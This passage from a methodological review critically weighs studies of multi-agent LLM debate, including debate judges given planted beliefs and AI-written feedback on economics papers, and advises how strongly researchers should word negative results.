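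Five wins out of 36 is a poor record, but if debate were exactly as good as the baseline everywhere, a 5% test would produce only about one significant win by chance. Debate therefore probably did help in some combinations, though it more often made no clear difference or did harm. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, says that current methods "fail to consistently outperform simpler single-agent strategies", which fits this evidence well. The longer paper wrongly reports that Society of Minds did worse than the baseline on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. Its own results put the system ahead on both maths benchmarks (94.9% to 93.6% and 75.4% to 72.9%) and level on a third benchmark.

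The baseline explains part of the negative result. These are three scores for GPT-4o-mini on the MMLU exam questions:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent, asked directly | 65.3% |
| Society of Minds | 74.7% |
| Single agent, told to think step by step | 80.7% |

Debate scores 9 points higher than the first agent but 6 points lower than the second. Society of Minds and ChatEval did not explicitly tell their agents to think step by step, so comparing them with the stronger baseline mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of that instruction. Both systems consistently improved when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction. But the mismatch can't explain everything, since the other three systems already included step-by-step reasoning and didn't reliably win either.

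They also varied the number of agents from three to nine and the number of rounds from two to four on three of the nine benchmarks. Adding agents or rounds usually changed accuracy little or lowered it. The exception was Exchange-of-Thought, which gives its agents different characters and estimates confidence from how much their answers vary. Its accuracy on school maths rose steadily with more agents and eventually exceeded the baseline's.

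The researchers conclude from this that poor settings can't be the general explanation for debate's weak results. Their evidence supports this for the number of agents and rounds, within the ranges they tested and in the systems where they could vary them. ChatEval had a fixed number of agents, and Exchange-of-Thought and AgentVerse, the fifth system, stop early, so each of these three was in only one of the two tests. Multi-Persona was in neither and ran throughout with its default devil, although Smit and colleagues had already shown that a different level of agreement could move it from last place to first. Each system had its own agent prompts, roles and kind of exchange, and the study never varied these separately.

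The statistics also don't rule out useful gains. The study counts every comparison with p above 0.05 as a tie, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two systems are equivalent. Its tests compare only three runs per system on the same questions, so they measure variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Counts of changed answers are more informative than win rates. Compared with a single agent asked directly, Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse corrected many wrong answers but also made many correct ones wrong. Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought made fewer changes of either kind. A better rule for when to accept a change might therefore help the first three methods more than extra rounds would.

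### What mixing models achieved

The positive finding comes from a simple change in which the program chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for each agent response. The table shows average accuracy over the nine benchmarks.

| System | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
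| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report relative gains of 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two single-model versions. Someone who could choose the better model would compare against that version instead. The first three systems then gain 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 points, and AgentVerse loses 1.7 points.

The best single agent, GPT-4o-mini thinking step by step, is an even stronger baseline. It averages 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly above all four mixed systems. This isn't visible in the paper's comparison, which uses the average across single agents, 72.5%. Mixing clearly improved Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought, but the table doesn't show a mixed panel beating its best member. A mixed panel might do so with matching prompts, since the step-by-step instruction improved the mixed versions too.

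The study also doesn't compare discussion with an independent vote between the two models, so the benefit may not come from discussion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion between different models can lower accuracy, even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones.

### Judges with planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues studied a task closer to judging. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about 100 scientific and technical subjects, for example whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each debater wrote three short speeches, at the same time as its opponent. Judges chose a claim before and after the debate, and members of discussion panels gave a third verdict after talking to one another. The judges were 507 people and eight language models, and the models gave more than 75,000 verdicts in over 40 experiments.

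Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy, where one model argued for one claim, left human accuracy about the same but made the judges more confident. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The results for models are less negative than the title suggests. When the models judged without special instructions, GPT-5.2's score rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. The models started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve through debate. Gemini 3 Flash, which began at 92.9%, could have gained at most 7.1 points.

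To create more errors, the researchers planted a general belief about the topic in the judge's prompt. The belief was either true or false, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They told the judge to rely on this belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind for strong reasons. With planted beliefs, debate significantly improved GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%).

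All the model panels had planted beliefs. Judges with a true belief were in the majority by one in half the panels and in the minority by one in the other half, so accuracy started near 50% by design. These experiments test whether a panel can overcome a planted error, which is a fair question about oversight, but they don't test whether discussion improves the verdicts of judges without planted beliefs.

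| Panel | Share correct of | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4, vote | panels | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies, vote | panels | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | panels | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 copies, discussion | judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion | judges | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed judges, discussion | judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
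| 7 mixed judges, discussion | judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The seven mixed judges are the clearest success. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006 after correction). Their accuracy had fallen by three points during the debate, though that drop was not significant, so the whole procedure gained three points.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. The panels drew on five models, but their judges also had different demographic personas, so the study can't separate their effects. The planted false beliefs also took hold less firmly in these panels, and the discussion may have led some judges back to facts they already knew. The figures count individual judges, but a user of the panel needs one verdict. The study did not test a vote with mixed panels, so it can't show whether discussion did better than voting.

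The study's case for voting over forced consensus has a similar weakness. Among panels of three Claude judges, voting finished nearly ten points ahead, with 53.8% against 44.0%. About half of that gap existed before the judges discussed the debate, when the majority verdicts were at 53.8% and 49.0%. One possible reason is that the judges' prompts differed. One asked for an independent vote, while the other announced a discussion that had to end in agreement.

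The remaining 4.9 points disappeared during the discussion, but the scoring rule may account for most of them, because it counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these made up 4.1% of the total. The individual verdicts are better evidence of conformity. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time in an ordinary discussion and 53.8% when the panel had to agree.

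Carro and colleagues also conclude that larger panels are no more accurate. But when votes were weighted in proportion to the judges' stated confidence, panels of seven scored 62.1% after the debate and panels of three scored 55.3%. Although this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.24), a gap of almost seven points is not evidence that size doesn't matter. The researchers rightly treated the 100 subjects, not the thousands of verdicts, as the independent observations. That makes their tests trustworthy, but with only 100 observations the tests can miss fairly large effects.

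### Which settings the panels left untested

The same study's null results can't show whether the number of rounds matters, because the researchers tested only one length of discussion. The discussion had three stages: a first judgement with key points, a response to the other judges, and a final verdict. This report counts these as round 0 and two further rounds. In an appendix, the researchers defend this length by citing earlier papers, but those papers disagree about whether more rounds help. The researchers also asked for no verdict at the middle stage, so their data can't show what a shorter discussion would have decided.

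All the exchanges between models were simultaneous. The researchers avoided sequential debates because their earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker. They assigned no roles such as critic or strict judge. The demographic personas were the closest thing to roles, but in the panels they changed together with the models. The researchers did test a persona separately on three small open models judging alone, as a way to plant a belief more firmly. It made little difference, with 77.9% of first verdicts matching the planted belief with a persona and 76.3% without one.

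The researchers did test presentation order, and for the small judges it determined whether debate appeared to help. Llama-3.1-8B, without a planted belief, was right 74.4% of the time before the debate. Afterwards it was right 83.3% of the time if the argument for the true claim came first and 42.4% if it came second. Reporting only one order would show either a gain of nine points or a loss of 32, and the published average, a fall to 62.8%, hides this difference. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. In the panels, the researchers shuffled the order in which the judges read one another, which prevents a consistent bias but doesn't measure the effect.

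The panel results therefore show only that two rounds of simultaneous discussion did not detectably improve panels of identical Claude Sonnet 4 judges with planted beliefs on simple choices between two claims. They leave open whether sequential exchange, assigned roles or a different number of rounds would help, and whether ordinary discussion would help judges who are free to use what they know.

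### Feedback on research papers

For each of 44 economics meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier research), Havranek and Irsova asked the paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving the paper. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from the multi-agent debate tools mad-research and paper-workshop. All the reports had the same template and length, and the authors did not know which system had written which. Havranek and Irsova had registered the plan beforehand.

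On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places higher than mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places higher than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If everyone ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research.

Unlike the other three studies, this one can rule out an average gain on its main measure, because both intervals lie entirely on the side of the single pass. The usual explanations for a negative result don't fit well. Havranek and Irsova built both debate tools and expected them to win, so they had little reason to neglect them. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so a lack of computation wasn't the problem. Forty-four papers were enough because the effect was large and each author compared all three reports on the same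 paper.

However, the experiment compares whole tools, so it can't show what went wrong. Discussion may have removed useful criticisms, or a step that merges the agents' comments may have made them bland. A different number of rounds or other roles might produce a better report. The authors' rankings also measure how useful a report seemed for a finished paper, which may differ from how much it would improve a draft. The task is to write feedback, so the result bears only indirectly on panels that give verdicts.

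The result also depended on who did the ranking. Among three AI judges, Gemini was the only one whose model family had written none of the reports, and it would have ranked paper-workshop first. A study that had used Gemini instead of the authors to save money would therefore have reported a success for debate. In a separate exercise, the AI judges almost always placed the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered theirs usually placed it first. Readers of a negative or positive result should check whether people or a model decided which output was better.

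### How strongly to word a negative result

The five wordings below go from the weakest claim to the strongest. In each, m is the equivalence margin, fixed in advance.

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "This configuration did not help on our items." | A fair baseline on the same items, and a full description of the configuration |
| "This configuration does not help by more than m points on items like these." | Also a sample from the kind of items named, and a 90% confidence interval for the gain whose upper end is below m |
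| "The best configuration we found does not help by more than m points." | Also a described search, equal tuning for the baseline, and a final test on fresh items |
| "None of the configurations we tested helps by more than m points." | An upper limit below m for every configuration, including those that failed or looked unpromising |
| "No configuration in this stated range helps by more than m points." | Also a list of every setting and its levels, tests of their combinations, and a reason to trust the gaps between the tested levels |

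Most negative results about debate justify only the first wording. One example is the poor result for the strict and lenient pair in *Beyond Consensus*, which tested one pair of roles at one length. Havranek and Irsova's results justify the second wording for their two tools and for meta-analyses in economics, with ranks in place of percentage points. Zhang and colleagues varied enough to say that more agents or rounds seldom helped, but they set no margin and did not vary the prompts, so their results don't justify the last two wordings.

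The third wording is often the best choice because it needs only one final test, which takes about 1,370 items in the earlier example with a 3-point margin. It also addresses the objection that the researchers chose a bad configuration, as long as their search included settings likely to matter. A search over rounds alone would have missed the agreement instruction that greatly changed Multi-Persona's results.

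For the fourth wording, every configuration has to pass the test. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure blocks the claim. It needs more items, though, because each extra configuration is another chance to fail. With the same margin and 20% of verdicts differing, about 3,600 items would give an 80% chance that all 27 panels in the earlier grid pass. This assumes that the panels' true gains are zero and their errors are independent. Panels that share items and first judgements would probably need fewer items. A specification curve can then show every result behind the claim.

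The fifth wording also covers configurations that nobody ran. If panels with one, two and four rounds all gain less than the margin, it is reasonable to assume the same for three rounds, but not for ten. A complete claim might read, "With three copies of this model, one to four rounds, these three sets of roles and either kind of exchange, discussion does not raise accuracy on these essays by more than 3 points over an independent vote."

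Prompts are harder to cover because their wordings don't lie on a scale. A researcher can either limit the claim to the exact texts tested or draw texts at random from a defined pool. If 20 random role texts all stay below the margin, then with 95% confidence at most about 14% of the pool exceeds it. The claim should then be about most of the pool, because an unusually good instruction could be among the texts not drawn.
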